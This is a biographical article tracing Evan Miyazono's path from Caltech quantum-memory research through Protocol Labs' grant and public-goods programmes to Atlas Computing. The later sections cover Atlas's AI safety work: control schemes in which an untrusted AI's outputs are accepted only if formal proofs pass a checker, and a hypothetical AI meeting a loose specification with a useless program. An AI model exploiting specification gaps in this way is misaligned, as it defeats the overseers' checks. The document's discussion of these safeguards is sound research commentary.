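# Evan Miyazono: his career from applied physics at Caltech to Protocol Labs and Atlas Computing

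## Who Miyazono is, and his doctoral work on quantum memories at Caltech

Evan Miyazono is an American applied physicist and the founder of Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. As a doctoral student, he built light-trapping devices for quantum networks. He then spent some years running research grants and funding experiments at Protocol Labs, the company behind the Filecoin data-storage network. His main proposal about AI is that systems should have to prove things about what they produce. Miyazono (2024) argued in *Atlas Computing updates*, a letter to supporters, that AI can have quantitative safety guarantees in limited domains, as other kinds of engineering do.

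His posts, in order:

- Until 2017: doctoral researcher in applied physics at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech).
- From May 2018 at the latest: Protocol Labs, where he led research for about five years and also ran Network Goods, a studio for new ways of funding public goods.
- From 2023: Atlas Computing, as founder, or as co-founder in the biography from the Foresight Institute.
- From 2025: research fellow at the nonprofit Convergent Research, a post that Atlas Computing announced in August of that year.

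Three terms from his later work need defining. A formal specification is a statement, in a mathematical language, of what a program must do. For example, a sorting program's output must hold exactly the items of the input, in order. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its formal specification. A focused research organization, or FRO, is a nonprofit team set up for a limited time to solve one technical problem that is too large for a university lab and not profitable enough for a start-up. Convergent Research launches FROs. The Hertz Foundation's *Adam Marblestone*, a profile of Convergent's chief executive, names E11 bio and Cultivarium as examples.

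Miyazono earned a bachelor's degree (2010) and a master's (2011) in materials science and engineering at Stanford, then moved to Caltech for a PhD. On his website, he describes himself as the first graduate student of Andrei Faraon, a Caltech physicist who builds optical devices on chips. He defended his thesis, *Nanophotonic Resonators for Optical Quantum Memories Based on Rare-Earth-Doped Materials* (Miyazono, 2017), on 5 April 2017. In the acknowledgements, he thanked Faraon for trusting him enough to take him on and recalled the times when the two were "figuring out our respective roles together".

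### Why a quantum network needs memories

Quantum communication carries information in the states of single photons. Its most developed use is quantum key distribution, which lets two parties share a secret key whose security depends on physics instead of on a hard mathematical problem. Loss in optical fibre limits the range of quantum communication. Even at its clearest wavelengths, fibre loses about 0.17 decibels of light per kilometre, so over 500 kilometres the loss reaches 85 decibels and about three photons in a billion arrive. A quantum network cannot boost the signal along the way as an ordinary network does, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state faithfully, and an amplifier adds noise that spoils the message.

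Ioana Craiciu was Miyazono's lab partner and later succeeded him on the project. In *Quantum Storage of Light Using Nanophotonic Resonators Coupled to Erbium Ion Ensembles*, Craiciu (2020) reported that the longest secure link through unbroken fibre was 509 kilometres. The line from Beijing to Shanghai covered 2,000 kilometres, but it needed 32 relay stations, and its users had to trust each one.

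A quantum repeater gets round the loss by dividing the route into short segments. Equipment on each segment creates a pair of entangled photons, whose states stay linked when they travel apart, and a quantum memory at each end of the segment stores one of the pair. A joint measurement on two neighbouring memories then links the far ends of their segments, and more of these measurements join up the whole route. Because photons get lost at random, the segments do not succeed at the same moment, so the memories on one segment must hold their photons until the neighbouring segment succeeds. Miyazono noted that with good enough memories, the chance of success falls polynomially with distance, rather than exponentially as it does in plain fibre. The requirement is strict, though, and according to Craiciu, most realistic repeater designs assume memories that give back more than 90% of the light.

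### Why erbium, and why a resonator

A memory of this kind holds the photon's state in a collection of atoms. Miyazono used ions of erbium, a rare earth element. The electrons that absorb and emit light in these ions sit inside filled outer shells, which shield them from electric disturbances in the surrounding crystal. This lets the ions keep a quantum state for a long time by the standards of solids, more than 4 milliseconds at low temperature in yttrium orthosilicate. He chose that crystal because its own atoms produce very little magnetic noise. Other rare earths keep a state as long or longer, but erbium absorbs and emits light at about 1,536 nanometres, in the band where telecom fibre loses the least light, so an erbium memory could connect to existing fibre.

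Because the shielding also makes an ion respond weakly to an incoming photon, experiments in ordinary crystals used enormous numbers of ions. Erbium is also hard to prepare for storage. A laser first has to sort the ions by pushing some of them through the excited state into a second ground level, where they stay out of the way. An excited erbium ion takes about 11 milliseconds to fall, and ions already in the second level drift back in about 100 milliseconds, so some return while the laser is still sorting others. In *Coupling of erbium dopants to yttrium orthosilicate photonic crystal cavities*, Miyazono, Zhong and colleagues (2015) calculated that a single laser could put at most 68% of the ions in the right level, and that cutting the excited lifetime by a factor of six would raise this to 90%.

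A nanophotonic resonator, a structure smaller than a hair's width that traps light, helps with both problems. The trapped photon passes the same ions again and again, so they have more chances to absorb it, and an excited ion inside the resonator emits faster. The speed-up is the Purcell factor. For an ion at the brightest point of a resonator tuned to it, the formula is

F = (3 / 4π²) × (λ / n)³ × (Q / V)

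Here λ is the wavelength and n is the refractive index of the material. Q, the quality factor, measures how many times the light oscillates before it leaks away, and V, the mode volume, is the space the trapped light occupies. F is large when light stays trapped for a long time in a small space.

Miyazono's first resonator had a measured Q of 11,400 and a simulated V of 1.65 (λ/n)³. The (λ/n)³ cancels, which leaves 0.076 × 11,400 / 1.65, or about 525. Miyazono and colleagues reported 517, presumably because they used unrounded inputs.

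Most ions sit away from the brightest point, so few come near that factor, and averaging over all of them brings it down to 116. An excited erbium ion can decay by several routes, and the resonator speeds up only one of them, which accounts for about 11% of decays. Multiplying 116 by 0.11 gives an expected reduction in lifetime of roughly thirteenfold, to about 0.9 milliseconds. The measured lifetime fell from 10.8 to 1.8 milliseconds, a factor of six. The team left this discrepancy to be resolved with later devices. Six was still the factor they had calculated for 90% sorting, but they did not demonstrate sorting that good in the device.

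### Two ways to build it

Small optical resonators usually start as a thin membrane, which helps keep light from leaking out. But good yttrium orthosilicate crystals grow only in bulk, and there was no good recipe for etching them with the dry methods used to make chips. Miyazono tried two ways around these problems.

The first was to carve the resonator from the doped crystal. A focused beam of gallium ions cut in from two angles, leaving a nanobeam, a suspended bar with a triangular cross-section, 1.38 micrometres wide at the top. Grooves spaced 570 nanometres apart served as mirrors. To tune the finished device to erbium's exact wavelength, he let nitrogen gas into the cold chamber, where it froze onto the bar and gradually shifted the resonance. On resonance and at low laser power, the ions reduced the transmitted light by about 40%; he expected a reduction of under 4% in a plain waveguide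 of the same 26-micrometre length. The effect might have been stronger, but in both of his best nanobeams the light was polarized along the crystal's weaker direction, which Miyazono attributed to "a combination of poor labeling and bad luck".

Carving requires someone to mill each device separately and realign the milling beam by hand between cuts, so even two nanobeams were unlikely to match, let alone a chip full of them. The second design therefore left the crystal whole and put the resonator on top. Silicon nitride's refractive index was not far enough above the crystal's to trap light well. Gallium arsenide films cracked, and fewer than 1% of the devices he patterned before transfer survived. Amorphous silicon worked. The team deposited a layer 380 nanometres thick and used standard chip-making tools to shape it into rings 11 micrometres in radius. Most of the light circulates inside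 the silicon, but some extends down to the erbium beneath.

Miyazono, Craiciu and colleagues reported the ring in *Coupling erbium dopants in yttrium orthosilicate to silicon photonic resonators and waveguides* (2017), to which Miyazono and Craiciu contributed equally. The ring trapped light far longer than the first nanobeam, and this made up for the weaker field at the ions. A useful single measure is cooperativity, the rate at which the ions absorb trapped light divided by the rate at which the resonator loses it. An ideal memory of this type needs a cooperativity of 1 and very little stray loss.

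| | Nanobeam | Silicon ring |
|---|---|---|
| Quality factor in the coupling measurement | 11,400 | 80,400 |
| Best quality factor by 2017 | 70,000 | 112,000 |
| Mode volume (cubic micrometres) | 1.05 | 2.93 |
| Cooperativity | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Light that gets through the coupler, one way | about 20% | about 2% |

Erbium's ground levels hold their population long enough for a quantum memory only at temperatures well below the 4 kelvin of liquid helium. The refrigerator that reached about half a kelvin had room for only one optical port, so light had to enter and leave through the same port. The nanobeam could work this way, but the ring could not because it lost 98% of the light at each crossing. The experiments closest to an actual memory therefore did not use the ring, although it was the design that could be mass-produced.

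Those experiments aimed at a protocol called the atomic frequency comb. A laser clears ions from evenly spaced frequency bands, and the remaining ions absorb light in the bands between them, called teeth. The comb absorbs a pulse of light and re-emits it after a delay equal to one divided by the spacing of the teeth, so a spacing of 6.6 megahertz gives a delay of about 150 nanoseconds. Miyazono made a comb in the ions of a nanobeam, but recording its spectrum took eight hours, and the echo he expected, under 0.1% of the input, was below the noise. Pairs of strong pulses produced a simpler kind of echo in the device. This method stores light, but it adds noise and cannot preserve the state of a single photon.

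Miyazono got better results with erbium-167, the only stable isotope of erbium with a nuclear spin, which has extra ground levels that can hold ions. In an erbium-167 crystal without a resonator, he cleared two thirds of the ions at a chosen frequency, whereas the deepest holes in ordinary erbium had reduced absorption by 5%. He then observed comb echoes with efficiencies of 0.17% and 0.22%. The thesis ends by proposing a nanobeam cut from erbium-167 crystal as the next device. Miyazono stated plainly that he had not demonstrated an optical quantum memory.

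### Credit, and what came after

The whole group designed the triangular nanobeam. Tian Zhong, a colleague in the lab, led the work that first proved the design, using crystals containing neodymium, another rare earth, at a wavelength of 883 nanometres. Zhong, Kindem and colleagues showed the light and the neodymium ions interacting inside such a cavity in *Nanophotonic coherent light-matter interfaces based on rare-earth-doped crystals*. Miyazono co-authored that paper and a second one that Zhong led, on improving the resonators, but he lists his contributions as helping with simulations and with assembling the optics. The erbium work was his. He fabricated and measured the nanobeam and wrote the paper with Faraon. He also made the silicon ring and measured it with Craiciu.

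Craiciu took over the project when Miyazono left. In her thesis, she writes that he was its lead researcher until 2017 and that his experimental setups, spectroscopy and resonator designs laid the groundwork for her results. She also thanks him for teaching her "everything from the very basics".

The nanobeam in erbium-167 came first. In *Nanophotonic quantum storage at telecommunications wavelength*, Craiciu, Lei and colleagues (2019), including Miyazono, stored very faint pulses of light in a device made by Jake Rochman, another student in the group. The fidelity, a measure of how well the returned state matches the original, was at least 93.7% for single photons, while no classical device can exceed two thirds. By Craiciu's account, this was the first quantum storage on a chip in the telecom band. But the device returned only 0.2% of the light after 165 nanoseconds and one part in 100,000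 after 10 microseconds. Two kilometres of ordinary fibre also delays light by about 10 microseconds, with a loss of less than a tenth of its strength, so a spool of fibre was still a better way to delay light.

Craiciu, Lei and colleagues (2020) returned to silicon on top of the crystal in *Multifunctional on-chip storage at telecommunication wavelength for quantum networks*. They added electrodes to a silicon resonator and used them to choose when to release the stored light, in steps of 50 nanoseconds, and to shift its frequency. Efficiency again stayed below 1%. Other physicists have since implanted the erbium in the silicon itself. *Quantum memory on a nanophotonic silicon chip* (2026) describes such a memory on a chip from a commercial foundry.

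By then Miyazono had long since left the field. According to his staff biography, Protocol Labs Research's *Evan Miyazono*, he pursued his doctorate out of curiosity and joined the company out of "a desire to build systems that affect real people". The earliest talk listed on the same page, given in Lisbon in May 2018, was about the company's grant programme for academic researchers.

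## Research grants and public-goods projects at Protocol Labs

Protocol Labs built two systems for storing data without a central owner. IPFS finds a file by a code derived from the file's contents, so anyone with a copy can supply it. Filecoin is a blockchain-based marketplace where people earn a digital currency for storing other people's files.

Miyazono gives no date for joining or leaving Protocol Labs. He says he started its research arm, which the company announced in April 2018, a year after he defended his thesis, so he had probably joined by then. He was still giving talks about his projects there in June 2023, and he founded Atlas Computing later that year. His two jobs at Protocol Labs, leading research and running Network Goods, seem to have overlapped. According to the biography for his October 2022 talk, *HyperCerts for Regenerative Cryptoeconomics*, he was running Network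 Goods after previously leading research, but the company still called him Research Team Lead in February 2023.

### Grants for outside academics

The grant programme began with requests for proposals, or RFPs. In each, Protocol Labs described an unsolved problem, set a maximum award and invited outsiders to apply. It initially committed $5 million, in awards of $5,000 to $200,000. It judged applicants on their experience and proposed direction, without requiring a complete solution. It was willing to fund several teams on the same problem, and their work had to be open for others to use.

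The first problems came from Filecoin, whose network was still more than two years from launch. A storage provider might charge for ten copies of a file and keep only one, so the company wanted better ways to prove that each copy exists and is still there months later. It also wanted a way to pick one participant at random to add the next block to the blockchain. The choice had to stay secret from everyone else until that participant acted, because an attacker who knew in advance could knock the chosen machine offline.

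In August 2021 the company added open grants, for which researchers proposed their own problems. Protocol Labs (2017) kept the rules in a public repository, which it last changed in August 2023. The awards were fixed:

- $60,000 for a year of doctoral work
- $100,000 for a year of postdoctoral work
- $80,000 towards a professor's sabbatical
- $40,000 for a professor's summer

Applicants sent applications of at most five pages. Staff checked that the application was complete, a technical committee reviewed it in depth, and the company aimed to answer within seven weeks. It usually gave the money as an unrestricted gift, because universities take a smaller cut of gifts, or none.

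Miyazono says the programme gave academics a total of $5 million in grants, the sum the company had promised at launch, and that he hired and managed a team of three to run it. By late August 2022 the programme had made 11 awards that year, eight of them open grants, so the newer kind of grant now outnumbered the RFPs.

The open grants lasted about a year and a half. In January 2023, Protocol Labs Research's *Pausing PL Research Open Research Grants* (2023) announced an immediate halt to the programme, which had awarded more than $1 million in the preceding year. Protocol Labs Research lists the announcement among Miyazono's posts. The post attributed the pause to a change in the company's funding plans and a temporary shift towards "clearly scoped research projects critical to our work", and acknowledged that money was hard to find elsewhere too. Cryptocurrency prices, including Filecoin's,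 had collapsed during 2022. Two RFPs stayed open, along with a route for proposals that fitted nowhere else, but the company later paused the whole programme indefinitely. A farewell post from Protocol Labs Research (2024) described the group as an organisation that might no longer exist.

### Independent researchers and metascience

Miyazono also led up to five independent researchers, nicknamed the AbstractionLab, whose work had little to do with Filecoin. Protocol Labs described three projects. Michael Hammersley and Alan Ransil worked with the MIT Energy Initiative on electricity grids that rely less on central control. Ransil also worked on a system for computing over scientific data, and Joel Gustafson helped build the Underlay, a public database of knowledge that records where each item came from. By the time Protocol Labs Research published its *AbstractionLab Update* (2021), the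 energy project had led to a conference paper that used formal verification to check the control rules for neighbours who trade power. The other two had mostly produced designs, talks and early tools.

The group's best-known work is Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*, about how people make and maintain open-source software, which anyone may use and change. Protocol Labs Research's *Nadia Eghbal* lists Eghbal, who had earlier worked at the code-hosting company GitHub, as a research scientist in the AbstractionLab. In an interview about the book, also titled *Nadia Eghbal*, AGM says she spent two years at Protocol Labs studying open-source software, which led to the book. Miyazono says he supported both the research and the writing.

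Eghbal's subject was close to Miyazono's interest in metascience, the study of how research is done and funded in order to improve it. In 2021 his group took on three summer associates to learn about metascience and running research programmes, among them Dwarkesh Patel, now a well-known podcaster. According to Protocol Labs Research's *Metaresearch*, Adam Marblestone, now the head of Convergent Research, became an adviser to the group that May.

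A recurring problem in this work was that people who write open-source software or do early research create a lot of value and keep very little of it. In a 2019 Idea Machines podcast interview, *Sciencing Science with Evan Miyazono*, he and the host discussed whether new legal structures could let these people keep more. The following March he published an explainer on SourceCred, an open-source project that Protocol Labs supported. SourceCred's software maps who contributed what to a project and how the contributions depend on each other, then calculates a score for each person, called cred. The project can then pay people in a currency called grain according to their cred. Miyazono saw this as a route to "permissionless employment", in which someone could earn a living from useful work without first getting hired.

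His team also supported Discourse Graphs, a project on how scientists share results. A discourse graph breaks research into separate questions, claims and pieces of evidence, and links evidence to the claims it supports or opposes. A lab can then publish each piece as it comes, instead of waiting until the whole study is finished and bundling many claims into a paper. In Protocol Labs' *Discourse Graphs and the Future of Science*, Miyazono and Matt Akamatsu, a biologist at the University of Washington, made the case for the method to Tom Kalil of the philanthropy Schmidt Futures. Akamatsu's lab uses it to find gaps in its knowledge and to give new members a first project. Discourse Graphs is still active and has published an analysis of the lab's graph and notes from a panel on open science in June 2026.

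### Network Goods and the idea of paying afterwards

Open-source software and published research are public goods, which are hard to sell because many people can use them without paying and without using them up. Petar Maymounkov, then a research scientist at Protocol Labs, discussed this problem in *Collaborators*, a Microsoft Research podcast by Huizinga, Maymounkov and Sitkiewicz. He explained that the company's decentralized products were a kind of public good, so the usual commercial incentives would not carry an idea from research to finished product, and that the company had set up a department to look for other incentives.

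Miyazono created and led a team for this, Network Goods. He says that it had up to 25 people, contractors included, and a budget of up to about $7 million a year. In two years it spun out five projects, whose legal forms he also gives:

- Hypercerts (nonprofit): digital certificates that record a piece of work done for the public benefit, so that funders can reward it afterwards.
- Funding the Commons (public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose): a conference series on how to pay for public goods.
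- The Open Impact Foundation (for-profit): a body that pools donations in legally separate "cells", as Open Impact Foundation's *Quick, efficient, transparent donating structures* describes them.
- gov4git (nonprofit): software that lets the contributors to an open-source project vote on its direction.
- Open Source Observer (for-profit): a data service that measures how much people use and build on open-source projects.

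Hypercerts and much of the data work are based mainly on retroactive funding, because it is easier to see which projects were useful than to predict which ones will be. If funders reliably reward good work after the fact, people can start in the hope of being paid later, and investors can cover their costs in return for a share of the reward. People had discussed such "impact certificates" since at least 2014, according to the Hypercerts Foundation. David Dalrymple presented the hypercert version at Funding the Commons in March 2022, and a small team began building it on the Ethereum blockchain late that year. Network Goods also supported Dalrymple's first proposal for the Open Agency Architecture, a design for safer AI.

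A hypercert records who did what work and when, and what effect the work had, or should have, over what period. It can also specify the owner's rights. In a hypothetical example, two programmers spend the first half of a year repairing a free software library. They issue a hypercert for the work, divide it into 100 shares, and sell 40 of them to a backer at $500 each, which gives them $20,000 to live on. A year later, a foundation finds that hospitals depend on the library, decides that the repair was worth $100,000 to it, and buys all the shares at $1,000 each. The backer receives $40,000, twice what it paid. The programmers receive $60,000, which brings their total to $80,000.

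The backer loses $20,000 if no one buys the shares later, so the price a backer will pay depends on how likely that purchase looks at the start. At $500 a share, the backer breaks even on average if there is a 50% chance that someone will pay $1,000. If the chance is only 20%, a share is worth $200 and the same 40 shares raise $8,000. A backer who wants some reward for the risk will pay even less.

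### Who judges, and who pays

Someone still has to decide what the repair was worth. The library might have recovered without these two programmers, or the hospitals might have switched to another library. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* lists how to judge this among the open questions, especially for work whose effects build up over many years, along with how to keep evaluators honest when they have a stake in the result.

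It also points out that retroactive funding can reward good outcomes but cannot penalize harmful ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project has an even chance of doing $1 million of good or $2 million of harm. On average it does $500,000 of harm, so nobody should start it. But its certificate will sell for either $1 million or nothing, so the certificate looks worth $500,000 to an investor.

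The hypercerts team left open how to judge projects, so a certificate works the same way whether a buyer asks an expert panel, holds a public vote or runs an auction. The Hypercerts Foundation keeps evaluations outside the certificate and links to them, so assessments from experts, peers or software can build up over time. Open Source Observer supplies some of the data by counting code changes, downloads and the other programs that rely on a project. It does this because, according to its *Learn More About Our Mission*, the present system rewards "marketing and grant writing ability over impact". These counts help measure use, but they cannot show what would have happened without the project, and none of these methods deals with the investor who profits from a dangerous gamble.

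The team gave a weaker answer about where the money would come from. It expected funders to buy for prestige, because they had promised to in advance, or because they understood that the system needs buyers. These reasons apply to funders who already have budgets and don't bring in new money.

### What came of the projects

Little money has passed through hypercerts. Hypercerts Foundation's *Announcements* (2025) reports that a retroactive fund in late 2023 collected 17 ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth under $40,000, and shared it among contributors to ZuConnect, an event in Istanbul. A 2024 funding round gave $60,000 to 35 projects, but these were building on hypercerts, and Protocol Labs was one of the three funders. A 2025 round offered $20,000 in matching money for nature restoration. Together, these sums are a small fraction of what Network Goods could spend in one year.

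The design also changed in 2025, according to Hypercerts Foundation's *December 2025* (2025). The project moved to AT Protocol, the open system beneath the social network Bluesky, and made tradable tokens optional. The foundation now talks more about a shared record that any funder can read than about investors who buy early and sell later. Its director, Holke Brammer, is a former research scientist at Protocol Labs and was scheduled to give a talk in July for DWeb Camp's *Funding Infrastructure on the Open Web* (2026). The largest planned use is a crowdfunding campaign for 100 land projects, with $500,000 in matching funds.

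Retroactive funding has gone much further at Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, which has run repeated rounds of it in its own token, OP. Carl Cervone and Raymond Cheng founded Open Source Observer, which has been used mainly in those rounds. According to Gitcoin's *Open Source Observer*, the service first gave voters data on the applicants and later ran the algorithms used to divide the money. Cheng was still giving talks about it in March 2026. The title of one, listed in Open Source Observer's *Talks*, puts the funding at more than 70 million OP across over 700 projects.

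Funding the Commons is also active. It grew out of a workshop in November 2021 and a two-day online meeting in March 2022, where speakers included Jaan Tallinn, a funder of existential-risk research. It billed its March 2026 event in San Francisco as its fifteenth gathering. Miyazono is still connected to this work as a director of the Public Goods Foundation, a nonprofit formed in 2024. The foundation lists both Funding the Commons and Open Source Observer under *Our Projects*.

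Less is recorded about the other two. Maymounkov developed gov4git with the economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, who needed a way to manage their jointly written book, *Plurality*. Plurality's *Plural Management Protocol* describes a scheme in which contributors would earn credits when others accepted their changes and spend them on votes about what to do next. The software was to use quadratic voting, in which one vote takes one credit, two take four and three take nine, so people can back a favourite cause strongly, but each extra vote takes more credits than the last. ecosyste.ms' *github.com/gov4git/gov4git*, an entry in a software index, records 33 stars from GitHub users and no new release for over a year, so the project looks dormant. The Open Impact Foundation has a website and an entry in the company's directory, Protocol Labs Network's *Open Impact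 Foundation (Arcological)*, but neither lists anything it has funded.

Protocol Labs has resumed giving research grants. The Hypercerts Foundation reports that the new grants platform saves each application as a hypercert.

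## The founding of Atlas Computing and its work on software specifications

Miyazono came to AI safety through a colleague at Protocol Labs, David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad. In December 2022, Dalrymple published an early draft of a plan for keeping powerful AI under control, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. People would build an explicit model of the part of the world an AI system could affect and specify which outcomes were acceptable. They would act on the system's proposals only after a check against the model showed that the results would stay within the specification, so nobody would have to trust the system's intentions.

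Dalrymple's plan was ambitious and hard to follow. Other researchers who had talked to him wrote a long explanation, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, because they thought the existing public explanations were insufficient. Miyazono had worked closely with Dalrymple and presented the plan in a June 2023 talk, alongside Filecoin and the Network Goods projects. According to Miyazono, Dalrymple and Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, jointly suggested that he start what became Atlas Computing.

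Atlas formed in October 2023, without an office. When Miyazono (2024) introduced it on the forum LessWrong the following April, in *Announcing Atlas Computing*, its two staff were Miyazono as chief executive and Daniel Windham as software lead. Windham later became chief technology officer. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Daniel Windham*, he had co-led software development on a successful programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, for making separate systems work together. The Foresight Institute calls Miyazono a co-founder in its biography of him but, on its page for his talk *Formally Scalable AI Oversight Through Specifications*, says only that he started Atlas.

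By the launch, Atlas had raised nearly $1 million, mostly from Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival. Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing* records a separate $100,000 grant, which the funder Open Philanthropy recommended for Atlas to explore topics in technical AI safety and develop proposals.

By then, Dalrymple had become a programme director at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. His plan had become an ARIA programme called Safeguarded AI, with £59 million to give out over four years. He did not work for Atlas, and Atlas received no money from ARIA. Atlas described the two efforts as complementary. ARIA would work on foundational questions, using systems such as the UK's electricity grid as test cases, while Atlas would build tools that did not depend on ARIA's results and find people to use them.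 Atlas reasoned that government departments would adopt ARIA's eventual results more readily if they were already using simple tools of this kind.

### Making an AI system show its evidence

Miyazono's argument starts from how people use AI now. Someone asks a model for a piece of software, and a person reviews the result by hand, if anyone reviews it at all. Atlas wanted to replace this with three steps:

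1. People write a specification that covers at least the basic safety requirements. They examine it with conventional software that involves no machine learning.
2. A separate AI system proposes a solution, along with evidence that the solution meets the specification. For software, this can be a mathematical proof.
3. A checker, which is again conventional software, tests the evidence and rejects the solution if the evidence fails.

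Users have to trust the proof checker and the specification, but not the AI system in the second step. The checker examines every step of the proof and rejects any false one, no matter who wrote it or why.

The scheme also relies on proofs being quick to check, though slow to find. Formal verification had already worked well where someone was willing to pay for it. Between 2012 and 2017, a DARPA programme built verified flight-control software that expert attackers could not break into. But verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. Nora Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, gives these figures in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. Atlas argued that if AI could write the proofs, formal verification could become widespread in years instead of decades.

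Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* explains why this would help defenders more than attackers. An AI that finds security flaws helps both sides, but defenders also have to install a patch for each flaw, and attackers can exploit the flaw until they do. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws before anyone looks for them. In his February 2024 letter, Miyazono also argued that if Atlas showed that products with safety guarantees were easy and rewarding to build, research money would move towards them and away from riskier kinds of AI.

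He did not present this as a replacement for other safety methods. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model judges outputs by written principles. These principles are often too subjective to check mechanically, but Atlas suggested that formal specifications could set strict minimum requirements to supplement them.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

The main objection is that a program can be proven to meet its specification and still not do what its user wants. For example, someone who wants a program that sorts a list of numbers might write the specification "the output is in order". Kevin Sullivan points out in course notes on formal proof that a program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. An AI system could deliver that useless program with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

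The obvious fix is to require that the output contain the same items as the input, but "the same items" is ambiguous. Given 3, 1, 3, a program might return 1, 3, which is in order and includes every number that appears in the input. To exclude this, the specification has to say that each number appears as many times in the output as in the input. Sorting is one of the simplest tasks in programming. A specification for a payment system or a power-grid controller has many more places for such a gap, which its author may not notice.

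*Verus Merge Sort Specification*, an undated exercise in Atlas's own code, had a similar problem. It turned English comments on a sorting program into specifications for Verus, a tool that checks programs written in the Rust language. According to one comment, if position i comes before position j, the value at i has to be "smaller than j". Read literally, this compares a value with a position. Even if "j" meant the value at j, "smaller" would forbid a list with two equal numbers. The formal version correctly requires the value at i to be less than or equal to the value at j, but writing it required guessing what the comment was meant to say.

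Verus then reported seven items verified and no errors. However, the code included an unproved assumption that merging two sorted lists gives a sorted list and keeps all the items. The function meant to define "the same items" was empty. Verus had proved that the program would finish without overrunning its memory, but not that it would sort. The project's notes list these gaps, although they also call the program "fully verified".

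Atlas answered the objection with specification validation, which means checking that a formal specification matches what people meant. It wanted tools to help people compare specifications and find edge cases in them. For the sorting program, such a tool might search for strange outputs that the specification permits, show the user that an empty list would count as a correct answer for 3, 1, 2, and prompt them to accept or reject it. Miyazono also wondered whether software could group and label the states a program can reach, so that people could tell intended behaviour from unintended.

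Others have since worked on the same problem. Microsoft Research's *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) describes a method in which the tester takes a small case, such as sorting 3, 1, 2, and tries to prove from the specification that the answer must be 1, 2, 3. If the specification also allows other answers, the proof fails, revealing the gap. The researchers warn that even a careful reader can miss subtle problems in a sorting specification that looks reasonable.

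A computer can prove that a program meets its specification because both are formal, but it can't check a specification against an intention that nobody has written down. A validation tool can at best show revealing cases to a person who will recognize a wrong one.

### From a roadmap to a specification editor

Atlas began by working out which tools were missing. In spring 2024 it arranged for the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute, to develop a roadmap for making formal methods much cheaper and easier to use. Shaowei Lin, who worked on the roadmap at Topos, gave a talk that May called *AI-assisted coding*. Lin argued for code that is "correct by construction", where the program and the argument for its correctness are developed together, over code that a language model generates one fragment at a time.

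Miyazono released the finished report in July 2024 and thanked Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for funding it. By September, Lin (2024) was emphasizing collaboration more in *Safety by Shared Synthesis*, using the term "shared synthesis" for people building specifications, programs and proofs together.

Windham and Lin were to spend the rest of the year on prototypes. Miyazono (2024) wrote in *Q4 kickoff update* that the first, InterAgent, would test whether ordinary software developers could easily write and debug formal specifications with help from AI. The plan was to start with Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A developer could then state in Lean what the translated program should do. Miyazono did not say in his next letters how the test turned out.

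The same question motivated a grant from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, which funded Miyazono and Windham to develop an AI tool for generating, reviewing and validating formal specifications for code. Atlas called the tool the Specification IDE (an IDE is an editor with built-in tools for programmers). Miyazono said in March 2025 that Atlas would begin with plain-language descriptions of cryptography and hoped to try other kinds of rules later.

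Atlas hired Jason Gross to work on it for the ten months of the grant. Gross had written his doctoral thesis at MIT on verified cryptographic code that now helps secure web traffic. He had left by mid-April, and Lin and Alexandre Rademaker took up the project part-time. Atlas also agreed to divide the work with another nonprofit, the Beneficial AI Foundation, which would verify that code met the specifications Atlas produced and validated.

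The grant does not seem to have produced a finished editor. In August 2025, Atlas Computing announced that much of its formal verification work would continue at Convergent Research, and linked to a blog post about how engineers might work from specifications, perhaps without ever seeing the code. Miyazono did not mention the editor in his letters of November 2025 or February 2026.

The other project from the launch got less far. Atlas wanted to show that specifications could describe physical systems as well as software. It proposed a contest in forecasting whether chemicals are toxic, modelled on CASP, a long-running contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. A list of a chemical's biological effects would serve as the specification language. Miyazono had already made the idea a lower priority in February 2024. He still expected to speak about it at a biotechnology conference that May,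 but then stopped mentioning it in his letters. This left a gap in the larger argument, because Dalrymple's architecture needs specifications for what happens in the world and Atlas never tested whether it could write them.

### The people who left, and the goals for 2024

Miyazono said that Gross left early to pursue ambitious projects in autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal statements. Gross founded the company Theorem with Rajashree Agrawal, a machine-learning engineer. According to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*, the company raised $6 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures and had four employees at the time.

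One of Theorem's first jobs is close to what Miyazono had in mind. A customer had a 1,500-page specification and an old program that kept crashing and was a hundred times too slow. Theorem reduced the document to an executable specification of a few hundred lines. Its AI then wrote 16,000 lines of new code, and the company checked that it met the short specification. By Theorem's account, the customer put the code into use without reading it. Whether that was wise depends mostly on how faithfully the short specification captured the original.

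Mehmet Sencan joined Atlas in July 2024 for a three-month project to prototype a device that could enforce agreed rules on the use of AI chips. Miyazono compared this with nuclear inspection, since a device could sit on every chip, whereas inspectors can't follow every atom of uranium. The work became a separate company, Earendil, with money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Miyazono as a senior adviser. Its plans included cleanroom recipes for security layers, which brought him back towards the chip-making he had done at Caltech. Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* judges that progress on this kind of secure hardware has stalled because it is expensive and brings in little revenue, but lists Earendil among the start-ups still working on better hardware.

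These spin-offs were not among the four goals that Miyazono had set for 2024 in his February letter.

| Goal for 2024 | Outcome by spring 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hold a 200-person conference on AI with provable safety properties | A summit of about 40 people, in March 2025 |
| Convince at least one relevant government official to help train more researchers in AI and formal verification | No success reported |
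| Convince NIST, the US standards agency, to add provable safety to the approaches it considers | No success reported |
| Find money and a leader for the toxicity contest | Shelved |

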